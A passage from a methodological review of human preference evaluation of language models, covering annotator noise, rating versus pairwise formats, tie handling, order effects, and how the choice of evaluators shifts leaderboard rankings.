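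The researchers assigned the categories by judgment, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. That rule largely explains why they placed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges under "no real attitude". The data are also scores rather than choices, so a person could lower an answer's score from 87 to 54 and still prefer it to the alternative.

The categories are still useful because each needs a different remedy. If someone constructs a new preference each time but picks A on 75% of occasions, the votes show a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable. If people have no attitude, collecting more votes adds nothing. Some problems also don't show up in repeated judgments. One evaluator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each will still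 judge consistently.

People can also fail to notice when someone misreports their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two answers and then explain why. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants detected the swap in 9% of these 200 trials. One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet.

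The experiment suggests that written explanations are weak evidence of a settled preference, since people readily wrote them for answers they had rejected. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The explanation page showed neither the other answer nor the letters A and B, so participants had to notice the swap from memory. Some of their explanations matched the answer they had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

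### When errors are not equal

Random errors can reverse a ranking if some items are harder to judge than others. Suppose A gives the better answer on 60 technical items and B on 40 simple ones. Evaluators err 30% of the time on the technical items and 5% on the simple ones. A receives 60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.05 = 44 votes out of 100, so B wins.

Errors that consistently favor one model have the same effect. If evaluators overlook factual mistakes in B's answers and so give B 20% of the items that A should have won, A's win rate falls from 60% to 48%.

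Wu tested whether errors matter more on close pairs of answers or on clear ones by training reward models, which learn to score answers from human choices. Wu reversed the 30% of choices where the two answers differed least in one version, and the 30% where they differed most in another. Errors on the close pairs did far more damage. In the smaller of the two models, they changed which answer the model preferred on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% for errors on the clear pairs. Real uncertainty should do less harm than this, because people who were guessing would get about half of the close pairs right, whereas Wu reversed all of them.

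Ghafouri and colleagues argue that real inconsistency is also skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of 0-to-100 ratings of how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of the evaluators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. But ordinary noise could produce this pattern. If a prompt deserves a 95, a careless rating can fall far below that but exceed it by only five points, so careless people will have lower averages even if they are no more permissive.

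Removing the most inconsistent evaluators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Filtering evaluators by consistency therefore affects the verdicts as well as the noise, because it changes whose judgments count.

### Two people and the treatment of ties

If two people have the same preferences and each errs independently 20% of the time, they will agree with each other on 68% of items, as often as each would agree with themselves when asked again. If they agree with each other less often than with themselves, that suggests their preferences differ. Qiu and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement for similarity ratings. When people repeated a rating, it was always within one point of their first, but two people's ratings were within one point of each other in only 78% to 84% of comparisons. Their standards probably differed, although people may have seemed more consistent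 than they were because they remembered their first ratings.

The treatment of ties can greatly change the reported agreement between people, as it does in MT-Bench. For *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two researchers in natural language processing ranked research proposals from four AI systems on ten topics. They ranked the proposals separately for novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness, and could tie them. Ma and colleagues turned the rankings into 150 comparisons between their own system and the other three.

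| Outcome | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or both tied | 44% |
| One tied, the other chose a winner | 46% |
| Opposite winners | 10% |

The two evaluators' agreement is 44% if only identical judgments count, or 90% if every comparison where they didn't choose opposite winners counts. The difference comes mainly from one evaluator, who called between 30% and 83% of comparisons ties, depending on the criterion, while the other called at most 17% ties. On clarity, they agreed exactly only 20% of the time but never chose opposite winners.

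The 90% figure makes agreement look high, because someone who ties every comparison can never contradict anyone. A stricter measure uses only the comparisons in which both people named a winner. Of the 150 comparisons, they chose opposite winners in 15 and agreed exactly in 66, some of which may have been joint ties. So when both named a winner, they agreed at most 81% of the time (66 of 81). The 44% rate of exact agreement is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 30% to 58%, because there were only ten topics. A study should report how often two people agree exactly, how often they choose opposite winners, and how often only one calls a tie, because a single percentage doesn't distinguish indifference from conflict.

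### Why people disagree about an answer

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two large datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences from the difference in grades. People disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was low, at 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

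The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded what seemed to divide people. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
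| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and a reasonable person could prefer either. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The two models followed different possible readings of this request. One described itself as a robust server, while the other displayed the server's command prompt.

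Evaluators also disagree over errors, because some miss them and others consider them unimportant. Causes of disagreement can combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, points out that people from different backgrounds may resolve the same ambiguity differently, so an unclear prompt can divide evaluators by background.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influence more than 75% of the disagreements, which are therefore not simple noise. Their examples make this plausible, but the amount of disagreement does not prove it. If four people shared a preference and each erred 20% of the time, they would be unanimous on only 41% of items, so noise alone could produce as much disagreement as MultiPref contains. One person might also change their mind when choosing between a long and a short answer of similar quality. Better evidence of real conflict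 comes from the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs on which people strongly preferred opposite answers. To separate preference from noise, researchers would need to show the same people the same pairs again.

The researchers' labels are also uncertain. Three of the researchers independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

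### Steady totals from uncertain verdicts

Total scores can be stable even when individual verdicts are hard to predict. In Ai, Liu and colleagues' *LLMAdBench* (2026), 12 people compared versions of a chatbot's answer that differed mainly in whether an advertisement appeared before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. They made 1,548 comparisons across 258 conversations with the advertisement labeled as sponsored, and another 1,548 across the same conversations without the label. Each verdict was A, B or a tie. Even a model that the researchers trained on these judgments predicted only 51% of the verdicts with the label and 56% without it.

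To test the totals, Ai and colleagues measured split-half reliability. They divided the conversations into two random halves, calculated a score for each of the four positions from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. Because each half has only half the data, they then applied the Spearman–Brown correction, which estimates the reliability of the full set from the correlation r between the halves:

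corrected reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Over 100 random splits, the corrected reliability of overall preference was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it. The uncorrected correlations would be about 0.95 and 0.93. Each position appears in 774 comparisons per condition, enough for many of the random errors to cancel out.

These figures are less reassuring for a ranking of language models. A correlation across four scores can be high even if two of them change places. Suppose one half gives the positions scores of 0.18, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.36, and the other half swaps the middle two. The correlation is 0.98 and the corrected reliability 0.99, higher than either published figure. The advertisement at the front also scored well below the favourite position in both conditions, whereas leading language models are often nearly tied. Ai and colleagues split the conversations rather than the people,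 so the same 12 evaluators judged both halves. The results show that this group's overall preferences hold across conversations, but another group might rank the positions differently.

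## Changing the form of the question

Researchers can also keep the answers the same and change what they ask about them. A person might choose the better of two answers, score each one separately, say how much better one is, or judge accuracy and then style. If the form of the question made no difference, all of these would produce the same ranking of the models.

### Ratings against choices

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings with choices on 500 pairs of answers, all written by a small model, Alpaca-7B. One group of 13 crowdworkers chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. Another group of 13 saw the 1,000 answers one at a time and rated each from 1 to 7. Both groups were to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgment. Four people judged each pair and each answer, and the researchers combined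 three of the four judgments. They then treated the higher-rated answer in each pair as the winner and checked whether the choices agreed.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Winner in one format, tie in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The formats disagreed on 59% of the pairs. (The paper's text gives 58%, but its table gives that figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo as an LLM judge.) They named opposite winners on only 14% of the pairs. In most of the other disagreements, one format recorded a tie. Ratings produced more ties than choices did, 41% against 31%. When both formats named a winner, they named the same one 66% of the time.

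Much of this disagreement may have nothing to do with the format, because different people gave the ratings and the choices. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well a fourth person's choice matched the combined choice of the other three, with half credit when only one side was a tie, and got 62.7%. Scoring the table the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1%, so one group's ratings matched another group's choices about as well as one person's choice matched other people's. The comparison is not exact, because three people's combined verdict is steadier than one person's, so two combined verdicts in the same format should match more often than these figures suggest. The format probably has some effect, but a second group making choices would also have disagreed with the first on many pairs.

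A third format raises the same doubt. When people saw both answers side by side and rated each from 1 to 7, their ratings implied a different result from the separate ratings on 58% of the pairs. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they compare. In one of their examples, people choosing between two answers preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while people giving ratings marked the dense one down. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite general pattern, in which ratings favour dense answers, so the examples don't establish a rule.

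The two formats give much more similar results when the same people use both. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), evaluators rated two answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then said which they preferred and how strongly. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. This probably overstates the agreement, because someone who has just given two answers a 4 and a 2 will hesitate to choose the second, and because the researchers discarded outlying votes before calculating the correlation.

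The choices still added information, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings had a consistent preference for one answer. Two answers can both deserve a 3 while one is slightly better, which may explain why so many of the disagreements Bansal and colleagues found involved a tie in one format.

### When the format changes which system looks better

Bansal and colleagues next tested whether the format could affect a comparison between systems. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo produce one set of ratings and one set of choices, and trained a reward model on each. In each system, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to every new instruction and the reward model selected one. The two systems therefore differed only in their reward models. Crowdworkers compared answers from both systems, and from Alpaca-7B without a reward model, with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 instructions.

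| Selector | Gain in win rate when people chose | Gain in win rate when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

The gains are relative to ordinary Alpaca, which won 33.9% of comparisons when people chose between answers. The selector trained on choices was 5.9 points ahead of the one trained on ratings when people chose, but 0.7 points behind when they rated each answer. Bansal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation favours systems tuned on the kind of feedback it uses. This is plausible, since a reward model trained on choices could learn to reward whatever stands out when two answers appear together.

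However, 553 instructions are too few to establish that the better system changes with the format. The 0.7-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the total swing of 6.6 points between formats has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points if the four win rates are independent. The experiment does suggest that choices can reveal an advantage that ratings miss.

### How averaged ratings can reverse a preference

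*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) proves that average ratings can put two systems in the wrong order even if the evaluator is perfectly consistent. This can happen when an evaluator privately values each answer on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 but has to report a whole number and always rounds up.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
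| Value of A's answer | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.90 |
| Value of B's answer | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.43 |
| Rating of A's answer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Rating of B's answer | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.33 |

The evaluator values A's answers more on average and would choose A on two of the three prompts, yet B has the higher average rating. Rounding added 0.1 to A's average and 0.9 to B's, a difference of 0.8. The order reverses whenever this difference is larger than the better system's true lead, which is 0.47 here.

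Rounding up adds less than one point to any answer, so a reversal is possible only when the true averages are less than a point apart. Leading models are often that close. A reversal also requires rounding to raise the lower average more than the higher one. If both models' answers are spread evenly between the whole numbers, rounding adds about half a point to each average and the order stays the same. The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not how common they are.

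A finer scale reduces the rounding problem, but people may still use the scale differently. Suppose four people rate B 5 points above A on a 100-point scale, and a fifth rates A 40 points above B. A's average is 4 points higher, although four of the five prefer B. The fifth person may care much more about the difference or may use more of the scale, and we can't tell which from the ratings. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend showing everyone the same best and worst possible answers to fix the ends of the scale. That may work for translation, but a story has no single best version.

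They also object to choices between individual answers, because a model can win most comparisons and still be the worse option if it fails disastrously in the rest. They propose that each person read several outputs from two systems and estimate the chance, from 0% to 100%, that one system is the better writer, deciding for themselves how much a rare disaster should count.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested this question against 1-to-5 ratings with 90 crowdworkers. For five prompts, each person read stories by human writers and by four versions of GPT-3, which were, from smallest to largest, ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The researchers expected each model to beat the next smaller one. They also expected human writers to beat ada and to tie with davinci, because people in earlier research could not distinguish davinci's text from human writing.

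| First system against second | Estimated chance that the first is better | First system's lead in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| babbage against ada | 69% | 0.64 |
| curie against babbage | 63% | 0.32 (not significant) |
| davinci against curie | 58% | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Human against ada | 58% | 0.82 |
| Human against davinci | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 |

The question about whole systems met all five expectations, and the ratings met two. The ratings still put all four GPT-3 models in the expected order, but two of the gaps were too small to be significant. They also put davinci above the human writers. This need not be an error, since readers who can't tell two authors apart may still prefer one.

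Ethayarajh and Jurafsky calculate that every test had close to 100% power, and conclude that too little data can't explain the missing results. This is hard to reconcile with the results, because power calculated from an observed difference is high only when the difference is clearly significant. The experiment also didn't ask people to choose between two individual stories, so it doesn't show whether ordinary pairwise comparison would have done better than ratings.

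### The case for choices

The main argument for asking people to choose rather than rate is that they need not share a scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin et al., 2026) tested this on Chinese paintings, with 50 paintings and five experts in each of three categories. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five criteria, rested for two days, and then compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same criteria, with a tie option. Kendall's W, which measures how alike several rankings are on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.795 for the experts' choices and 0.697 for their ratings.

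That comparison favours choices, because each expert compared a painting with about 24 others but rated it only once. A fairer comparison converts the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs and compares individual verdicts. Direct choices still produced more agreement, but by a smaller margin. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two people, was 0.373 for the direct choices and 0.306 for the converted ratings. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs with direct choices and on 29% with converted ratings.

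The choices took about 108 hours of the experts' time and the ratings about 7. The study doesn't show whether repeated ratings over the same 108 hours would have produced as much agreement. The experts also always rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they began to compare them. A person can look back and forth between two paintings more easily than between two long answers, so the advantage of choices over ratings may be smaller for text.

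Choices alone can't show whether the winner is any good. Zhao and colleagues therefore combined the formats. They used choices to order the paintings, and used the ratings on which the experts largely agreed to place that order on the 1-to-5 scale.

With text, the two formats can produce similar rankings when the models differ widely. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, used both formats to evaluate 30 models across ten Indian languages. Three crowdworkers judged each item, both by choosing between answers and by scoring single answers on language, task quality and whether the model had made things up. GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B were at the top in both formats, and Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B were at the bottom. According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, system rankings based on scores from 0 to 100 also correlated strongly with those based on comparisons in a 2016 translation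 trial. These results don't show whether the formats would agree on which of several closely matched models is best.

An experiment with LLM judges gives one reason to have answers scored separately instead of asking for a choice between them. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had losing answers rewritten to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared two answers, and in 9% when they scored each answer separately. Seeing two answers together may draw attention to differences that don't matter. The experiment had no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether people are equally vulnerable.

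### Left and right, first and second

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts and colleagues tested whether the order of the answers affects human verdicts by adding a second copy of 10% of the pairs with their answers switched. On average, the verdicts stayed consistent more than 90% of the time, so order and ordinary inconsistency together changed fewer than one in ten. Repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was only 68% after three days, but many of the models in *PARIKSHA* were far apart in quality, which makes a verdict easier to repeat.

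Even a small order effect matters if one model always appears first. Suppose evaluators pick the first answer regardless of quality on 10% of items and split evenly between A and B on the rest. If A always comes first, it wins 55% of the time, which would look like a lead of 35 rating points on Arena's scale. If each model comes first half the time, A wins 50%. Randomizing the order turns a bias towards one model into noise, though it still leaves the effect on individual verdicts. With random order, a true win rate of 60% would be measured as 59%.

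Order may also have affected other human data, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In the data of Wang and colleagues, people preferred the second answer on 41.6% of pairs and the first on 36.5%. The researchers suggest that people may remember the later answer better, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. People also rated the second answer higher on 39.3% of pairs and the first higher on 33.9%. This fits the explanation that stronger models wrote more of the second answers, although order could also have affected the ratings.

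Among Zhao and colleagues' art experts, the share of comparisons won by the painting labelled A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%. The experts may have favoured that position, or better paintings may have appeared there more often. Showing the same pair in both orders would distinguish between these explanations.

Order may matter more when people are busy with something else. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collects votes from programmers while they work by showing them two code suggestions, one above the other, in random order. A programmer can accept the first suggestion without reading the second, so *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses only the votes in which the programmer accepted the second. This removes both careless and careful votes for the first suggestion. In the remaining data the second suggestion always wins, so a judge that always picked it would match every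 vote unless the researchers shuffled the order again.

LLM judges can have much stronger order effects. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of LLM judges in several languages, the judges picked the answer shown first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the answer shown second in both orders in 4.2%. They reached the same verdict about the answers in both orders in only 64.8%. The tasks differ from those in *PARIKSHA*, so 64.8% for LLMs against more than 90% for people is only a rough comparison.

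The question can also name the two systems in either order. In an experiment with image generators, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked people for the chance that system X was better than Y and for the chance that Y was better than X. The strength of the preference did not differ significantly between the two wordings.

### Ties and forced choices

A study can let people declare a tie or force them to choose. Wang and colleagues forced a choice, unless both answers were too bad to compare, because they wanted people to look closely at small differences instead of staying neutral.

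A forced choice doesn't bias the result if evaluators who see no difference guess evenly. Suppose A is better on 45 of 100 items, B is better on 35, and evaluators see no difference on the other 20. With ties counted as half a win, A's win rate is 55%. Random guesses also give A 55% on average, with slightly more noise. But if evaluators pick the longer answer on those 20, and B's is always longer, B wins 55 to 45. A tie option would have prevented this bias.

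Forcing people to choose also doesn't remove ties from the combined verdicts. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 22% of pairs ended with an overall preference of zero because the evaluators disagreed. For example, if two people slightly prefer the first answer and one slightly prefers the second, the average rounds to zero. A tie option would have shown whether these people were indifferent or preferred different answers.

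The opposite problem arises when researchers turn disagreement into a tie. Watts and colleagues offered a tie option and took the majority verdict of three people. If one person voted for A, one for B and one for a tie, they recorded a tie. In the final data, that item looks the same as one where all three people saw no difference, so researchers should keep the individual votes.

People also differ widely in how often they use a tie option. The art experts' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these experts overlooked real differences in quality, but the experts may equally have been more candid about close cases.

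Asking LLM judges to compare two answers directly can almost eliminate ties. Tripathi and colleagues gave four LLM judges pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well. The judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but when asked to score the answers instead, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time. Equal scores were correct because the answers were equally good on the stated criterion. On other material, a judge that gives many equal scores might be missing real differences.

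### How much better

Some studies ask how much better the preferred answer is. Wang and colleagues let raters judge either answer to be slightly better, better or much better. They coded these six options from −3 to 3, with no zero.

Counting the strength of preferences can change which model wins. Suppose raters find A slightly better on 60 items and B much better on the other 40. A wins 60% of comparisons, but if "slightly better" counts as one point and "much better" as three, B leads by 120 points to 60. The points system takes account of Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's worry about a model that usually wins narrowly but sometimes fails badly. It also brings back a problem with ratings, since it assumes that "much better" is worth exactly three times as much as "slightly better" and that everyone uses the words the same way.

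More options also give people more ways to disagree. Weighted kappa for the original *HelpSteer2-Preference* votes was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar votes on each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the pairs that averaged zero raised it to 0.878. The filtered data may be better for training a reward model, but the higher figures only measure agreement among the votes that were kept, so 0.489 is a better estimate of how well people agree when they use this scale.

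### One overall question or several

A single question about overall quality leaves each person to decide how much accuracy, clarity and style should count. Separate questions make the criteria explicit, but someone still has to combine the results. If answer A is clearer and better organized but only B is correct, A wins on two of three criteria, yet most people who need the fact would choose B. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore advise researchers to also ask for an overall preference, rather than average the criteria with equal weight.

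The advantage of choices over ratings may also depend on the criterion. Zhao and colleagues found that it was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour. They suggest that comparison helps more when the scoring guide leaves more room for interpretation. If so, studies that ask only about overall quality would benefit most from choices.

Two questions about the same pair of answers can even have opposite winners. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had 100 university students each judge the same 400 pairs of answers to questions from the discussion sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. One answer in each pair came from a real user and the other from an AI system. The students said which answer looked more like a real user's and which one they would prefer to like or endorse.

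In 134 of the pairs, a language model wrote its answer without an example from the site to imitate. A majority of students thought the AI answer looked more human in only 6.7% of these pairs, but a majority preferred it in 60.4%. The two majorities picked different answers in 76 pairs (56.7%), and in 74 of those, most students preferred the AI answer although they thought the other one looked more human. The real users would therefore rank far ahead of the AI if the ranking were based on which answer looked more human, but behind it if the ranking were based on preference.

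An answer can be pleasant to read without sounding like a forum post, so the students' two judgments were consistent. The AI answers that imitated a real example looked more human, winning 25.4% of pairs on that question, but students preferred them about as often as before, at 63.4%. Zhang and colleagues randomized the order of the answers but put both questions on one page. They acknowledge that the first question may have influenced the second, for instance by making students think about who wrote each answer before they said which they liked. Giving each question to a separate group would show how much the preference depends on seeing the first question.

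## Changing who judges

A researcher who needs pairwise comparisons can hire crowdworkers, recruit experts or let users judge their own conversations. The choice affects the cost and, if these groups judge differently, partly determines how models rank on a leaderboard.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref. For each of MultiPref's 10,461 items, two crowdworkers and two experts judged answers from two of six models. On 2,885 items, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, as did the two experts. The crowdworkers' verdict still differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these items, and on 9.2% of them the two groups picked opposite winners. Yet ranking the six models by the experts' votes gave the same order as ranking them by the crowdworkers' votes.

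MT-Bench gave a similar result on a smaller scale. The benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited both judged 292 items, and neither group was split on 246 of them. The two groups' verdicts differed on 30.5% of those 246 items, and they named opposite winners on 8.5%, or 21 items. Both groups ranked the study's six models in the same order.

These reversals could come from random error alone, so they don't show that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose all four people share the same preferences, each errs independently on 20% of items, and nobody declares a tie. The two experts would agree with each other, and so would the two crowdworkers, on 46% of items. On 11% of those, the two pairs would choose opposite answers, which is more than the 9.2% in MultiPref. The MT-Bench result also suggests that expertise may not be the cause, since two groups of experts reversed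 each other about as often as experts and crowdworkers did.

The existing votes would allow a better test. One could regroup each item's two experts and two crowdworkers into two pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If these mixed pairs reversed each other as often as the expert and crowdworker pools do, the type of evaluator would make no difference. Jha doesn't report this comparison.

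The pools' disagreement was about the same for the closest third of model pairs (48%) as for the most unequal third (51%). This fits less easily with simple error, which should cause more disagreement when two models are close in quality. But the gap between two models is only a rough guide to how hard an item is to judge, because a strong and a weak model can write equally good answers to an easy prompt.

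### What counts as a pool's verdict

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of all items, so a pool of two often has no majority. Jha tried several rules for reaching a verdict when they disagreed.

| Verdict when a pool is split | Pools' verdicts differ | Opposite winners | Kendall's tau between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A if either person chose A, otherwise B | 44.9% | 29.8% | 1.00 |
| Always a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 1.00 |
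| B if either person chose B, otherwise a tie | 36.6% | 9.4% | 1.00 |
| A if either person chose A, otherwise a tie | 49.8% | 16.8% | 0.47 |

The 2.5% and the earlier 9.2% describe the same items, about 265 of them, which make up 2.5% of all 10,461 items and 9.2% of the 2,885 without a split. The 29.8% comes from the rule Jha used for the main ranking, and it exaggerates the conflict. This rule records a reversal even if both experts and one crowdworker chose B and only the other crowdworker chose A.

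Only the last rule changed the ranking, moving four of the six models. The mirror-image rule did not change it, so Jha treats the change as an artefact of the dataset, in which B won 1.78 times as often as A.

### From six models to twenty

The identical rankings could mean that rankings are robust to a change of evaluators, or only that these six models' win rates were far enough apart. Jha therefore measured how much each model's win rate changed between the pools. The changes ranged from −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models swap places if the lower one's change exceeds the higher one's by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so if it follows a bell curve, the closest pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping.

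To project this to larger leaderboards, Jha spread K models evenly over the same range of win rates, about 20 points, and treated each neighbouring pair as a separate chance of a swap. If p is the chance that one pair keeps its order, then

chance that at least one pair swaps = 1 − p^(K − 1)

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that one pair keeps its order | Jha's chance of at least one swap | Chance with sampling noise removed |
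|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 94% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 80% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 66% | 0.9997 | 0.999 |

The last column corrects for chance disagreements on individual items, which would make the two pools' win rates differ slightly even if their preferences were the same. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, and at the disagreement rates of Jha's main rule, this noise has a standard deviation of about 1 point. Since variances add, the remaining shift has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points (1.9² ≈ 1.0² + 1.6²). The correction lowers the risk for six models but hardly changes it for twenty.

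The projection is too optimistic because it assumes even spacing. The gaps in the real six-model ranking are 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. With these gaps, the formula gives a chance of about 0.6, not 0.28, that at least one model moves. Jha is more confident in the projection because resampling the real items also moved at least one model 28% of the time. That match looks like a coincidence, since the formula gives 0.28 only for evenly spaced models. The two methods also estimate different chances, because resampling keeps the actual differences between these two pools, which happened to leave the order intact, while the formula draws new differences at random.

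Treating swaps as independent also understates the risk that the order will change. If three models were equally good, their six possible orders would be equally likely, so the order would have a 1 in 6 chance of staying the same. The formula would give 1 in 4 (½ × ½).

The main uncertainty is whether expertise causes the shift. Two separate groups of crowdworkers would also have members with different habits, and their win rates might differ as much as those of crowdworkers and experts. The projection therefore describes what happens when the evaluators change, whether or not expertise is the reason.

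"At least one swap" is also a weak criterion, since two neighbours far down the list can meet it by trading places. Swaps matter most at the top, where models are often very close. Arena's top ten models in November 2026 spanned 26 rating points, so neighbours differed by an average of only about 0.4 percentage points in win rate. A shift of the size Jha measured could easily reorder them.

*Ideation Arena* (2026), which ranks AI systems by the research ideas they produce, found its ranking more stable, using more than 6,000 votes from experts. Its researchers dropped a random half of the evaluators 200 times, and the resulting rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.980 with the full one. But the remaining evaluators had also contributed to the full ranking, which raises the correlation, and they were the same kind of expert as those dropped. The test shows that the ranking doesn't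 depend on a few individuals, but it doesn't show what a different pool of evaluators would have chosen.

### Which humans an LLM judge agrees with

The choice of human annotators also affects how well an LLM judge appears to match people. Jha had three open-weight models judge MultiPref items and found that all three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts.

| LLM judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers |
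|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

These figures cover only the items on which a judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. When all items are included, the differences are in the same direction but shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points. Their size is uncertain, and for two of the judges the interval reaches zero.

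Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences, since developers often train models on them, but had no record of the judges' training data to check this. It may also be that the two pools declared ties at different rates, and the judges' rate happened to be closer to the crowd's.

Other choices affected the judges far more. Switching the order of the answers reversed their preferences on 24% to 45% of items. When Jha changed only the output format, from a structured object to a bare label, one judge gave the same verdict as before on 47% of items. When a judge is this unstable, a few extra points of agreement with one pool are hard to interpret.

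### Age, country and language

MultiPref's two pools of evaluators differ in expertise. Other studies divide evaluators by age, ethnicity, politics or country, but their evaluators usually write their own prompts, so any difference between groups' judgments may come from the prompts as well as the people.

The largest such study is HUMAINE, by researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits study participants (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). In the study, 23,404 people in the US and UK talked to two anonymous models at once, on any topic, for at least three turns, and then said which model was better. The researchers ranked 28 models overall and within each group of participants, and calculated how far a model's rank in a group was from its overall rank.

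| Groups defined by | Average shift in position |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and came first overall.

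Some movement in the rankings is inevitable, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But noise should affect the results for age no more than those for ethnicity or politics, because there are only three age groups and each contains more people than most of the ethnic or political groups. The larger shift for age is therefore probably real. It doesn't necessarily mean that older people judge the same answers differently, since Petrova and colleagues didn't control the topics.

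People from different groups ask about different things. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, for example, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. The topic also affected how the models ranked. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

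Rankings varied by region, too. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, LLaMA-7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7B seven places higher in Africa. But the regional groups were small. The US and UK samples were designed to include at least 300 people each, which leaves about 900 for the rest of the world. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, any of about ten models could come first, so small regional samples would produce large shifts in rank even if people everywhere had the same preferences.

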